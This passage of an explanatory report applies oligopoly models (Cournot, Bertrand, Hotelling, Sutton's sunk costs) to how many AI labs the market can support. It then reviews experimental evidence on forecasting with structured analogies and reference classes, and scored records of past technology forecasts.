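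Economists often use Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 model to work out how many firms a market can support at a given fixed cost. Each firm chooses how much to sell, and the price settles at the level where customers buy everything the firms offer. Suppose the price is *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is the total amount sold, and each unit costs *c* to produce. A firm that sells *q* while its rivals sell *R* earns (*a* − *b*(*q* + *R*) − *c*)*q* before fixed costs. Its profit is highest when selling slightly more would no longer add to it, which is when *a* − *c* − *bR* − 2*bq* = 0.

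If there are *n* identical firms, *R* is (*n* − 1)*q*, and solving for *q* gives (*a* − *c*)/(*b*(*n* + 1)). The price is then *c* + (*a* − *c*)/(*n* + 1), which is above cost but gets closer to it with each new firm. Multiplying the margin on each unit by the number of units gives each firm's earnings:

(*a* − *c*)² / (*b*(*n* + 1)²)

Firms can stay in the market as long as what each one earns covers the fixed cost *F*. If *a* is 30, *b* is 1 and *c* is 10, then (*a* − *c*)²/*b*, which can stand for the size of the market, is 400. With *F* at 16, four firms each earn 400/(4 + 1)² = 16, just enough to cover it. A fifth firm would reduce each firm's earnings to about 11, and all five would lose money.

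| Fixed cost | Firms that survive | Price (each unit costs 10) | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 12 | 17 percent |
| 16 | 4 | 14 | 29 percent |
| 25 | 3 | 15 | 33 percent |
| 100 | 1 | 20 | 50 percent |

In every row, the firms have a healthy gross margin but no profit after the fixed cost. They make a profit when the fixed cost falls between the values in two rows. If it is 17, for example, the market has room for only three firms, and each earns 25 before the fixed cost and 8 after it. A fourth firm would stay out because it would earn only 16 and lose money. This is essentially Amodei's forecast for AI, in which a few firms earn moderate profits because one more entrant would eliminate those profits.

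The predicted number of firms depends on which fixed cost one uses. Goldstein and Salib argue that training costs little relative to demand, putting the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion, against more than $13 billion of expected revenue for OpenAI in 2025. But a lab also has to pay for its next model to stay in the market. Amodei gave Patel a round-number example of a lab whose current model cost $1 billion and which is already spending $10 billion on the successor. Patel suggested that a lab that stopped training would make a profit for two months and then lose its margins. The relevant fixed cost, *F*, is therefore the recurring cost of keeping up, which is much higher than the cost of the last training run.

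Goldstein and Salib have a stronger argument about companies just behind the leaders. They cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $12.5 million two years later. If the cost of laying railroad track had fallen this fast in the nineteenth century, they argue, a second railroad could soon have entered at a fraction of the first one's cost, and no monopoly would have lasted long.

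Entering the AI industry at the frontier is becoming more expensive, while entering with a model as good as last year's best is becoming much cheaper. Comparisons with industries that were expensive to enter, such as chip fabrication, carry over if customers will pay a premium for the best model. Narayanan and Kapur think they won't for a growing share of uses.

### When the fixed cost grows with the market

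In the Cournot model, the number of firms depends only on the ratio of the market's size to the fixed cost, so a growing market doesn't always make room for more firms. If the market in the example grows tenfold, from 400 to 4,000, and *F* stays at 16, the number of firms rises from 4 to 14. But if *F* also grows tenfold, to 160, there are still 4 firms. If *F* grows 25-fold, to 400, there are only 2.

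Fixed costs often grow with the market because firms choose to increase them. John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the classic study of this, calls entry costs "exogenous" when technology sets them, as when a factory has to be a certain size, and "endogenous" when firms decide how much to spend on advertising or research to attract customers. Each extra point of market share is worth more in a larger market, so firms spend more to win it, and newcomers have to match them.

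Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, worked through a numerical example. As long as the entry cost is exogenous, the number of firms in their example is the square root of the ratio of market sales to that cost, which they set at 101. The number rises to a little over three when sales reach about 1,000. Beyond that size, firms start competing on quality and the number slowly falls, toward a limit of about 2.6 under Sutton's equations, however large the market becomes. With a constant entry cost, a market of 100,000 would support 31 firms. Customers still gained from the competition on quality, because quality rose by much more than price.

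The theory has some support from real industries. Sutton examined twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, compared markets with endogenous costs to markets with exogenous costs and confirmed most of the predictions. Minimum concentration was higher in the markets with endogenous costs, and it fell more slowly as the market grew.

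However, Sutton's result is only a lower bound on concentration. It can rule out an industry of thirty small firms, but it can't distinguish between four large firms and one. So it counts against forecasts of many frontier developers but is consistent with both the cloud comparison and the monopoly comparison.

AI labs look like a clear case of endogenous costs, because they decide how large a model to train. Korinek and Vipra report that the computing power used for leading models grew about 4.1-fold a year over 15 years, and spending on it about 3.1-fold. They argue that the number of firms a market of a given size can support is therefore shrinking fast, which pushes the industry towards natural monopoly. But the market is growing too, and they say it is unclear whether costs or the market will grow faster.

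In the Cournot model, the number of firms a market can support depends heavily on whether the market grows as fast as the fixed cost. If there are four firms at the start and the fixed cost grows 3.1-fold a year while the market only doubles, there is room for three firms after one year, two after two years and one after three. If the market also grows 3.1-fold a year, there is room for four throughout. In the same interview with Patel, Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue had grown roughly tenfold in each of 2024 and 2025, but one company's revenue can grow much faster than its market if it is taking customers from others.

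Neither trend can last forever. Korinek and Vipra expect training costs to grow more slowly as they become a significant part of the economy. Amodei does too, and thinks labs will start to report profits then. But in the Cournot model, more firms enter when the fixed cost levels off in a growing market, which reduces those profits. Amodei's forecast therefore depends on another barrier to entry, such as the expertise that he thinks even a very rich newcomer would lack.

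The history of Korinek and Vipra's paper shows the risk of reading too much into a market's current state. When they circulated a first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technological lead. By November 2024, 16 labs had surpassed the original GPT-4, including xAI, which had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra by then described competition as fierce, although the economic forces in their paper had not gone away.

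In the November 2024 version of their paper, Korinek and Vipra call an AI market with one or two winners only a "plausible concern", although Fideres cites them as predicting it. They say digital platforms became concentrated through economies of scale, network effects, data feedback and user inertia. AI models also have economies of scale and user inertia, but their network effects are much weaker.

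### Price competition and how different the models are

In 1883 Joseph Bertrand objected that firms usually choose prices, not quantities. If two firms sell identical products, customers buy from the cheaper one. Each firm can then gain the whole market by slightly undercutting the other, so the price falls until it equals the cost of one more unit. In the example above, the price would fall to 10 with only two firms, and neither would recover any of its fixed cost.

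This makes the commodity forecast harder to defend. If a second firm knows that it will never recover its costs, it has no reason to enter, and the first firm is left with a monopoly. Several developers can keep selling frontier models at cost only if the money for training comes from another source. That source could be an advertising business, as with Meta's Llama, or investors who have already spent the money. Narayanan and Kapur think the labs will pay for training by selling products built on their models.

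Which of the two theories fits AI depends partly on computing capacity. A firm that undercuts its rivals can't take all their customers if it lacks the chips to serve them. The economists David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that firms that build capacity before competing on price can end up with the Cournot result. Narayanan and Kapur write that SemiAnalysis expects scarce computing power to keep the labs' gross margins high. They disagree because they expect investment and more efficient software to end the shortage.

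The other question is how different the models are from one another, which economists usually study with Harold Hotelling's 1929 model. In it, customers are spread evenly along a street with one firm at each end. Each customer buys one unit and dislikes distance, and crossing the whole street would cost *t*. When both firms choose their best price, they charge *c* + *t*, where *c* is the cost of supplying one unit. The street can stand for any difference in taste, such as whether someone prefers Claude's writing or GPT's. If *t* is zero, the models are commodities and the result is the same as Bertrand's. If *t* is 4 and *c* is 10, each firm charges 14, as in the Cournot example with four firms.

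The forecasts of "a few firms with margins" and "a commodity" are therefore similar in that both include several developers at the frontier. They differ mainly on whether capacity limits price cuts and on the size of *t*, and nobody can determine either from the history of railroads.

Narayanan and Kapur believe *t* is small. The leading models cluster near the top of hundreds of published benchmarks, so customers can see that they are similar. Apple, by contrast, avoids competing on measurable specifications and sells its products on how well they work. Korinek and Vipra also called the leading models close substitutes in 2024, based on a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The top model led the second by 37 points, which meant it would win about 55 percent of votes between the two.

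But a vote of 55 to 45 doesn't show how strong people's preferences are. The vote could split that way if the models were nearly identical and people chose almost at random. It could also split that way if 55 percent of people strongly preferred one model and 45 percent strongly preferred the other, in which case both developers could charge well above cost. Goldstein and Salib, like Amodei, think the differences matter to users, who may keep paying for more than one model. Narayanan and Kapur themselves mention the users who protested until OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, and describe this as attachment to a model's tone or "personality", which suggests that *t* isn't zero for everyone.

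Prices are another way to test whether models are commodities. If they were, a model's price would depend on the cost of running it and not on the cost of training it. Du estimated that when training costs rise by 10 percent, prices rise by about 4 percent. This is weak evidence against pure commodity pricing, because models that cost more to train often cost more to run as well. A better test would compare the prices of equally capable models with similar running costs.

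### AI that does AI research

AI models are starting to do some of the work of building better AI models. This could concentrate the industry, and it has no close precedent in the older industries. Computers have helped engineers design new computers for decades, but rival firms could usually buy the same machines, whereas an AI lab can keep its best model to itself.

Korinek and Vipra describe an intelligence feedback loop, in which a lab with better internal models makes faster progress on the next one, so its lead grows unless further progress gets harder too quickly. If a model could eventually improve itself without people, they write, the leader could outpace all its rivals and become a large monopoly. They mention that AI produced more than a quarter of Google's new code in late 2024. By February 2026 Amodei was saying that models wrote 90 percent of the code at Anthropic, though he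 called this a very weak measure of productivity.

Amodei used the same feature to argue against his own forecast, saying that the ability to build models could spread until no company has a lasting advantage in anything. Patel thought this might happen in AI sooner than in other industries, since AI research depends heavily on raw intelligence and few technologies spread as fast as improvements in AI algorithms. Amodei replied that parts of AI research are moving more slowly than coding, and that once models build other models the whole economy will speed up together.

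Narayanan and Kapur consider a runaway lead highly implausible. They leave the full argument to a longer paper and mainly point out that such a jump would have no historical precedent and that policymakers and investors need plans for a world where it doesn't happen. The lack of a precedent is not a strong objection, because research done by the product itself has no precedent either. Their better evidence is that knowledge spreads quickly between labs, which have adopted each major training method at nearly the same time. But this record comes mostly from years when people did nearly all of the research.

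The disagreement is over whether a lead grows faster than it erodes. Suppose a lab is three months ahead of its rivals. Each year its better tools add 50 percent to the lead, while departing staff, published research and imitation take away 30 percent. After five years the lead is about seven and a half months. If the percentages are reversed, it shrinks to about one month. In Amodei's scenario, an extreme version of the second case, anyone with access to a capable model can catch up.

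Better tools add less to a lead if each further improvement is harder to make. Amodei told Patel that pretraining was still bringing gains and that reinforcement learning had begun to scale in the same way, with models' results on tasks such as maths contests rising with the logarithm of training time. Each further gain of the same size then requires multiplying the training time. The leader has to keep multiplying its spending to pull away, unless its own AI finds more efficient methods.

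The effect on the number of firms depends on where the gains come from. Better algorithms that spread quickly could even reduce the cost of entry, but gains from private models running on enormous amounts of computing power will raise the cost of keeping up, which implies fewer firms in the Cournot model.

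## Experiments on forecasting with analogies and reference classes

Researchers have tested whether people who compare a situation with past cases forecast better than people who don't, mostly with questions about disputes and world politics. They generally found that making such comparisons helps a little, but the few business questions they included give weaker support.

### Structured analogies

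*Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) reports the experiment that most resembles how people argue about AI. Green and Armstrong suspected that people who forecast by analogy usually stop looking once they find one case that supports their view. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, after comparing it with the British port of Milford Haven. Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

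Their procedure separates remembering cases from making the forecast:

1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the situation and, where possible, a list of ways it could end.
2. The administrator recruits experts, ideally at least five.
3. Each expert lists as many similar cases as possible, without yet considering how similar they are.
4. The expert notes similarities and differences, rates each case from 0 to 10 for similarity, and picks the outcome on the list that best matches how the case ended.
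5. The administrator turns these answers into a forecast by a fixed rule. Green and Armstrong used the outcome of the case that the expert rated most similar.

One test question was about a phone company's hostile bid for a smaller rival. An expert compared it with a bank takeover (rated 8 for similarity), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The forecast was that the bid would succeed at about the price offered, because the expert had matched that outcome to the bank takeover. The bidder, Alltel, actually bought only the mobile business of its target, CenturyTel, which was the outcome the expert had matched to the least similar case.

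Green and Armstrong emailed disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts to experts on conflict or forecasting, and threw out answers from anyone who recognized them. Some experts followed the procedure, and others picked an outcome without it. Each conflict had three to six possible outcomes, so guessing would be right 28 percent of the time on average.

The table also includes a rival method, which Green tested on the same eight conflicts in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005). Students played the parties in each conflict, and their decision became the forecast.

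| Conflict | Guessing (percent right) | Unaided experts | Structured analogies | Student role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile bid for a phone company | 25 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| Artists' sit-in at a gallery | 17 | 10 | 27 | 29 |
| Sports players' demand for 55 percent of revenue | 25 | 18 | 57 | 60 |
| Employee's complaint about a downgraded job | 25 | 31 | 36 | 60 |
| Manufacturer's investment in new plants | 33 | 36 | 38 | 59 |
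| Appliance maker's offer to a supermarket chain | 33 | 38 | 50 | 75 |
| Two countries' dispute over river water | 33 | 50 | 92 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 73 | 57 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 46 | 62 |

The unaided experts made 106 forecasts and were right 32 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. The 97 forecasts made with structured analogies were right 46 percent of the time and were more accurate on seven of the eight conflicts.

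Most of the advantage came from the water dispute and the sports players' demand. On the other six conflicts, structured analogies averaged 36 percent accuracy and unaided experts 31 percent. Three of those six were commercial: the hostile bid, the investment in new plants and the supermarket offer. On these three, structured analogies were right 32 percent of the time, against 25 percent for unaided experts and 30 percent for guessing. The commercial conflicts are the most relevant to AI companies, but the comparison rests on only 32 structured-analogies forecasts.

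Green and Armstrong's most impressive figure, 60 percent accuracy, comes from experts who thought of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest one, their own or that of someone close to them. These experts made only 23 forecasts, fewer than three per conflict, and the remaining forecasts were 39 percent accurate. The number of cases also mattered by itself, with 38 percent accuracy for experts who thought of one case and 56 percent for those who thought of two or more.

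Listing more cases may not have caused the improvement. Experts chose how many to list, and those who could remember several may have known more about that kind of dispute. General experience doesn't seem to explain the difference, because specialists with at least five years in conflict management did slightly worse than the rest.

The main result is open to a similar doubt because Green and Armstrong did not always assign experts to the two methods at random. They sent out equal numbers of each version at first, but few people completed the longer analogies questionnaire, so most later invitations used that version. They argued that random assignment was unnecessary because they wanted expertise, not a representative sample. But experts willing to fill in a longer form may also be more careful forecasters, which could account for some of the 14-point gap.

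The experiment suggests that people who list analogies should stick to them. After completing the procedure, experts also gave their own forecasts, which were right 42 percent of the time. In the 22 cases where an expert's forecast contradicted their own analogies, the forecast was right 25 percent of the time, while the fixed rule would have been right 45 percent of the time. A forecaster who lists several industries that consolidated and then explains why AI will be different is similarly contradicting their own analogies.

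Role-play did better than structured analogies on seven of the eight conflicts, without using any history. It may work well for disputes because a few parties make the decision, and students can play them. Simulating a market with thousands of buyers would be much harder, but the method might suit a negotiation between an AI lab and its cloud supplier.

Green and Armstrong also tested whether people forecast better when they think about frequencies without recalling real cases. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2004) compared experts with novices on the same eight conflicts. Experts were right 32 percent of the time and undergraduates 29 percent, according to INFORMS, which published the study. Green and Armstrong then asked novices to imagine 100 similar situations and estimate how many would end in each way. Their 89 forecasts were no more accurate than the 96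 in a comparison group. People presumably imagine cases that fit the opinions they already hold, so an outside view needs real cases.

### Later tests and product sales

Before their experiment, Green and Armstrong found almost no evidence on forecasting by analogy. One exception was a 1993 study by McIntyre, Achabal and Miller, who used a structured method based on past cases to forecast sales during promotions. They tested the method on two products, and its forecasts were no more accurate than an expert buyer's.

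*Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) later tested a simplified version of structured analogies on two government schemes in an EU country. One gave students up to €400 towards a laptop, and the other taught parents about internet safety. Experts forecast the answers to five questions, such as what share of eligible students would buy a laptop. Twenty used their own judgement, and twenty others first recalled and rated analogies. The second group then made the final forecasts themselves, unlike the experts in Green and Armstrong's procedure.

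The average error was 95 percent of the correct answer for unaided experts and 87 percent for those using analogies, a relative improvement of 8.4 percent. But the analogies group did worse on two of the five questions, including the one about laptop purchases, which is the closest to a sales forecast. The overall improvement also depends on a single question, about how many weeks it would take for half of eligible students to join the laptop scheme. Without it, the average error would be 65 percent for unaided experts and 72 percent for the analogies group.

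A third group, of ten experts, used the Delphi method, in which people forecast anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Their final forecasts had an average error of 69 percent. Their first-round forecasts, made with unaided judgement, were more accurate than the analogies group's on four of the five questions. So the difference between the groups of experts was at least as large as any effect of the analogies.

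Five more experts met, compared analogies and agreed on joint forecasts. Their error was 43 percent, the lowest of all. Analogies may work better when people pool them, as the group came up with three or four per scheme, while experts working alone averaged about one. However, all five were highly experienced, and Nikolopoulos and colleagues did not run a similar discussion without analogies, so the experts' experience or the discussion itself may explain the lower error.

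### The Good Judgment Project's training

Much larger experiments took place in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran until 2015. Five university-based teams competed. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and scored them on hundreds of questions about world events.

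In the first year, the team randomly assigned 2,400 volunteers to twelve groups of about 200, as Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues describe in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*. Volunteers received training in probability, training in thinking through scenarios, or no training. Some worked alone, some saw other people's forecasts, some worked in teams and some traded in a prediction market.

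The team later merged the two courses into one with ten principles. The first was to use "comparison classes", another name for reference classes. Others included looking for information, updating forecasts, using statistical models, learning from past mistakes and considering unlikely events. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that the training, which took less than an hour, improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent over four years. An improvement of that size would lower an average score of 0.20 to between 0.178 and 0.188.

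This is a small gain, but it is better evidence than Green and Armstrong's because of the random assignment. Training helped, but comparison classes may not have been the reason, because trained volunteers also learned to average several estimates and to watch for biases such as overconfidence. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014) lists all of these, along with working in teams, which also improved accuracy.

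Training may have worked partly by encouraging effort. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, notes that trained forecasters made more predictions per question than untrained ones, although the training also seems to have had a direct effect.

The researchers also asked trained volunteers which principles they had used. Kokotajlo reports that comparison classes were the only principle with a significant positive relationship to accuracy. But volunteers chose which principles to use, and good forecasters may have chosen differently from bad ones. Questions with obvious precedents may also be easier for everyone. Chang and colleagues recommended research to isolate which parts of the training worked. The simplest way would be to teach one randomly chosen group only about comparison classes and another group everything else.

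### What good forecasters write

People may not remember accurately how they reached a forecast, so Karvetski and colleagues studied the reasons forecasters wrote down at the time. One 2019 question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range ballistic missile within about three months. One forecaster wrote about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored, and another noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017. Karvetski and colleagues count the second reason as using a comparison class because it gives some idea of how often such launches happen.

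They trained software to recognize this kind of reasoning, using 200 written explanations, half of which contained a comparison class. The software then gave every other explanation a score between 0 and 1. It relied on words like "last", "average" and "year", and its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with human ratings. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.)

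Karvetski and colleagues compared these scores with the accuracy of 485 paid online workers in a 2019 tournament and found a correlation of 0.18. In four years of Good Judgment Project data, covering 69,263 forecasts, the correlation was 0.32, the highest of any feature they measured. The software's scores correlated more strongly with accuracy than forecasters' own reports of when they had used a comparison class, which had a correlation of 0.15 in the final year.

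A correlation of 0.32 means that differences in this score account for about 10 percent of the variation in accuracy between forecasters, and using comparison classes may not be the cause of even that much. People who wrote longer explanations tended to score higher, though length alone predicted accuracy less well. The best forecasters were also more likely to weigh competing arguments, which predicted accuracy almost as well as the comparison-class score in the Good Judgment data and slightly better in 2019. Careful people probably do all of these things, and telling a careless forecaster to cite a precedent might not help much.

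Karvetski and colleagues found that training made people more likely to use comparison classes, which is consistent with the idea that training improves forecasts in this way. But training also changed other features of their explanations. The two studies therefore make it plausible that looking at past cases improves forecasts, but they don't establish how much of the improvement from training comes from that habit.

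### Choosing a reference class by rule

Research on company sales is closer to the question about AI. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (Theising, 2024) tested rules for choosing reference classes on data from 21,808 US firms between 1950 and 2019.

To forecast a firm's sales growth over the next three years, for example, Theising's method looks for firms that were similar at some date at least three years ago, in variables such as past growth and profit margins. Their growth over the following three years is already known, and it becomes the forecast. If a quarter of them shrank, the forecast is a 25 percent chance that the firm will shrink. The method ranks firms on each variable, which limits the influence of extreme values, and requires at least 20 matches.

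Theising compared this with simpler rules. One used all firms from recent years, another used firms in the same industry, and a third, proposed by Mauboussin and Callahan in 2015, grouped firms by sales. A weakness of the third rule is that it never compares firms just below a group's boundary with firms just above it, even though they can be very similar.

Theising checked the forecasts by looking at where actual results fell within the predicted ranges. If the forecasts are good, a tenth of firms should land in the lowest tenth of their range, a tenth in the next, and so on. Past sales growth and past operating margins were particularly useful for choosing similar firms. Condensing many variables into a few combined ones improved the results by 38 to 71 percent, depending on how far ahead the forecast was.

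This is good evidence that a rule can choose useful business comparisons without anyone picking the cases by hand. It also shows that the choice of rule matters a lot. But the test measures whether the stated probabilities are right, and a forecast can pass it while being too vague to use. For example, a class containing every firm in the economy might give accurate probabilities for firms in general without helping to predict how a particular firm will do.

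Sales growth is also much easier to study than industry structure, because there are thousands of firms with new results every year and far fewer industries to compare with AI. Narayanan and Kapur's six capital-heavy industries would fall well short of Theising's minimum of 20. Theising's method also assumes that the relationship between a firm's characteristics and its later growth stays fairly stable, which may not be true in an industry whose product helps develop its own successor.

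Reference classes can also be combined with an expert's opinion. Theising describes a correction that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, which moves the expert's forecast towards the average of the class:

adjusted forecast = class average + *r* × (expert's forecast − class average)

Here *r* is the correlation between the expert's past predictions and what happened. If similar firms grew by 6 percent a year, an analyst predicts 20 percent and *r* is 0.3, the adjusted forecast is 6 + 0.3 × (20 − 6), or 10.2 percent. An expert with no skill has an *r* of 0, so the forecast is the class average. Nobody knows *r* for people who predict the structure of new industries, because they rarely make enough forecasts that can be checked to calculate it.

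### The reference class problem

The same case can belong to many reference classes, each with a different base rate. The logician John Venn raised this problem in the nineteenth century with the example of a fifty-year-old Englishman who has tuberculosis. Someone estimating how long he will live could use data on all men, all Englishmen over fifty or all tuberculosis patients, and would get a different answer from each. Hans Reichenbach introduced the term "reference class" in 1949.

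Narayanan and Kapur's six industries, which together gave a base rate of 67 percent for thin margins, illustrate the problem. If the class includes only cloud computing and chip fabrication, on the grounds that AI is a computing industry, the base rate is 0 percent. If it includes only railroads, electricity, telecoms and aviation, the base rate is 100 percent. People who agree on the facts about each industry can still get different base rates if they disagree about which industries resemble AI.

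Larger reference classes give steadier base rates but include less similar cases, while smaller ones are more relevant but a single unusual case can change the answer. Dan Lovallo and Kahneman wrote that choosing the right class "involves both art and science". Theising's backtest makes some of that choice more scientific, but only because there are enough results to find out which rule for choosing a class works best.

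Even an imperfect reference class can be better than none. When Kahneman helped to design a course for Israeli high schools, his team estimated that a proposal would take 18 to 30 months. He then asked a team member with experience of similar projects how they had gone. The colleague said that about 40 percent of those teams had given up and none of the others had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team took eight. The colleague had known this when making the original estimate but had not used it.

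Forecasters often respond to the reference class problem by using several classes and combining the results. This is a sensible default because if one class is too optimistic and another too pessimistic, their errors partly cancel out. The Good Judgment Project taught volunteers to average when they had more than one estimate.

Averaging estimates from several reference classes can't remove an error that all the classes share. Suppose every class gives an estimate that is 20 percentage points too high because the classes all leave out software, and each estimate also has an independent error of typically 15 points. The typical error of one class is √(20² + 15²), or 25 points. With nine classes, it is √(20² + 15²/9), or about 21 points. With a thousand, it would still be about 20. To reduce the shared error, a forecaster would need to add software classes, such as databases, rather than more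 railroads and canals.

Green and Armstrong's data offer a little support for this objection. They tried four ways of combining all 210 analogies their experts listed, including giving more weight to those with higher similarity ratings. The combined forecasts were right 39 or 40 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the rule that used only each expert's closest case. Including the less similar cases seems to have made the forecasts less accurate, although the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

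A forecaster needs a reason to prefer one reference class to another, and that reason usually comes from a view about causes. A forecaster who thinks fixed costs matter most will pick different industries from one who thinks switching costs do. Averaging their two base rates makes sense if both causes matter, but if one forecaster is wrong about AI, the average will be worse than the other's estimate alone. The reference class does not replace the theory, but it can help test it by showing how often the predicted outcome occurred when the supposed cause was present.

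### Short questions and long forecasts

Kokotajlo writes that the Good Judgment Project's questions were generally about events more than a month but less than a year away. The conflicts in Green and Armstrong's experiments each ended in a single decision, such as whether to accept an offer. In both cases, the researchers could list the possible outcomes in advance. Forecasting the final structure of a young industry is much harder, because it depends on thousands of decisions by companies, customers and governments, and some of the eventual leaders may not exist yet.

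The evidence on longer forecasts is less encouraging. In an earlier project, Tetlock scored 284 experts' forecasts on political and economic questions up to 20 years ahead. FFI, Norway's defence research institute, notes in a 2021 review that the experts struggled to beat guessing as the horizon approached three to five years. Kokotajlo points out that simple statistical rules beat all of the human experts. This supports the outside view, but those rules relied on long records of comparable events.

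A more recent study by Tetlock and others, *Long range subjective probability*, examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 over periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance. The AI industry changes much faster. For example, OpenAI's rivals overtook the original GPT-4 within two years.

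Kokotajlo argues that the habits of good forecasters are probably general, because people who did well on one kind of geopolitical question tended to do well on others. That is a reason to start with base rates when forecasting AI, including those from large samples of industries. But none of these experiments asked anyone to predict how many firms would survive in a new industry, or which layer would earn the profit. A forecast for the end of 2030 also looks about four years ahead, a range at which Tetlock's experts had begun to do no better than guessing.

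## Scored records of past technology forecasts

Several groups of researchers have scored technology forecasts made from the 1960s to the 1990s. The share they judged correct ranges from 14 to 89 percent. Some of that spread reflects the forecasters' skill, but much of it comes from differences in how the researchers scored the forecasts.

### The year 2000, as seen from 1967

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright asked a panel of technologists and futurists to judge the list. The panel rated fewer than half of the forecasts as good and timely.

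Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes how Albright scored the forecasts. Eight judges independently marked each one from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", short for "What were they thinking?"), with 3 meaning that the innovation had not happened yet but still might. Albright averaged the marks and counted the forecasts with an average of 2 or lower as accurate, which was about 45 percent of them.

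About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, while none of the other eight fields did better than 50 percent. The judges rated the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and widespread business use of computers highest, and those of human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining among the lowest. Albright suggested that computing was easier to forecast because its capabilities were already rising steadily in 1967 and its costs were falling.

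AI capabilities also follow measurable trends, so this is encouraging for forecasts of what AI models will be able to do, but less so for forecasts of the industry's structure. In 1967, Kahn and Wiener correctly predicted that businesses would come to depend on computers, but their forecast did not cover whether IBM would still be the company selling them.

Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on the list. They put 25 other innovations on a list of less likely ones, with odds of up to five to one in favour. Muehlhauser infers that they gave each of the original 100 a probability above 83 percent. A forecaster who said 83 percent for all 100 and saw 45 come true would have a Brier score of 0.39, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent every time.

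Kahn and Wiener wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, but Muehlhauser takes this to apply to their broad scenarios and not to their list of innovations. He also notes that nobody polled other experts about the same innovations in 1967, so it is hard to tell whether 45 percent was a good result.

### Getting the date right

A harder test is whether an event happened close to the year the forecaster named. The Tauri Group, a consultancy that later became part of Bryce Space and Technology, ran this test for the US Defense Department. Its analysts took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

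The team allowed an error of 30 percent of the forecast's length in either direction. A 1990 forecast of an event in 2000, for example, succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the team's published success rates as about 38 or 39 percent for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14 percent for longer ones.

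The academic version of this work, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), looked at nine attributes of each forecast, including its subject and source. Only the forecasting method and how far ahead the forecast looked significantly affected accuracy. Forecasts that extended measured trends did best on timing. Forecasts based on expert opinion were the most likely to come true eventually, though often not on time.

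A claim that AI will consolidate as the cloud did resembles the experts' forecasts. It could well come true at some point, but an investor or regulator needs to know roughly when.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same rule to forecasts at least ten years ahead. The study, done for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, covered economics, population and the environment as well as technology. Mullins's team took 769 forecasts from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000 and could check 435 of them, of which 152 (35 percent) succeeded.

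| Method | Forecasts checked | Succeeded | Percent | Reports they came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending measured trends | 80 | 38 | 48 | 3 |
| Describing trends in words | 37 | 15 | 41 | 1 |
| Mathematical models | 109 | 41 | 38 | 5 |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 40 | 30 | 4 |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 10 | 16 | 1 |

The table leaves out two categories with fewer than ten forecasts each. The study had no category for forecasting by analogy, so it gives no direct evidence on that method.

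The differences between methods are weaker evidence than they appear, because the forecasts for some methods all came from a single report. For example, all the expert opinions came from a 1964 study that Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer wrote for RAND, a research organization that advised the US Air Force. A different panel of experts might have done much better.

Technology forecasts succeeded 37 percent of the time and economic forecasts 18 percent. A prediction about how many firms will sell AI models, and at what margin, is more like an economic forecast. But more than half of the economic forecasts used games and scenarios, and Mullins cautions that this method may partly explain their lower success rate.

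Forecasts more than 20 years ahead did about as well as ten-year forecasts, whereas in the Tauri Group's earlier study long forecasts did far worse. The 30 percent rule may help explain the later result, since it gives a ten-year forecast a six-year window and a thirty-year forecast an eighteen-year window, but the earlier study used the same rule. The choice of documents therefore seems to matter at least as much as the length of the forecast. Using that rule, the Tauri Group found success rates for long-range technology forecasts of 14 percent in one set of documents and 37 percent in another.

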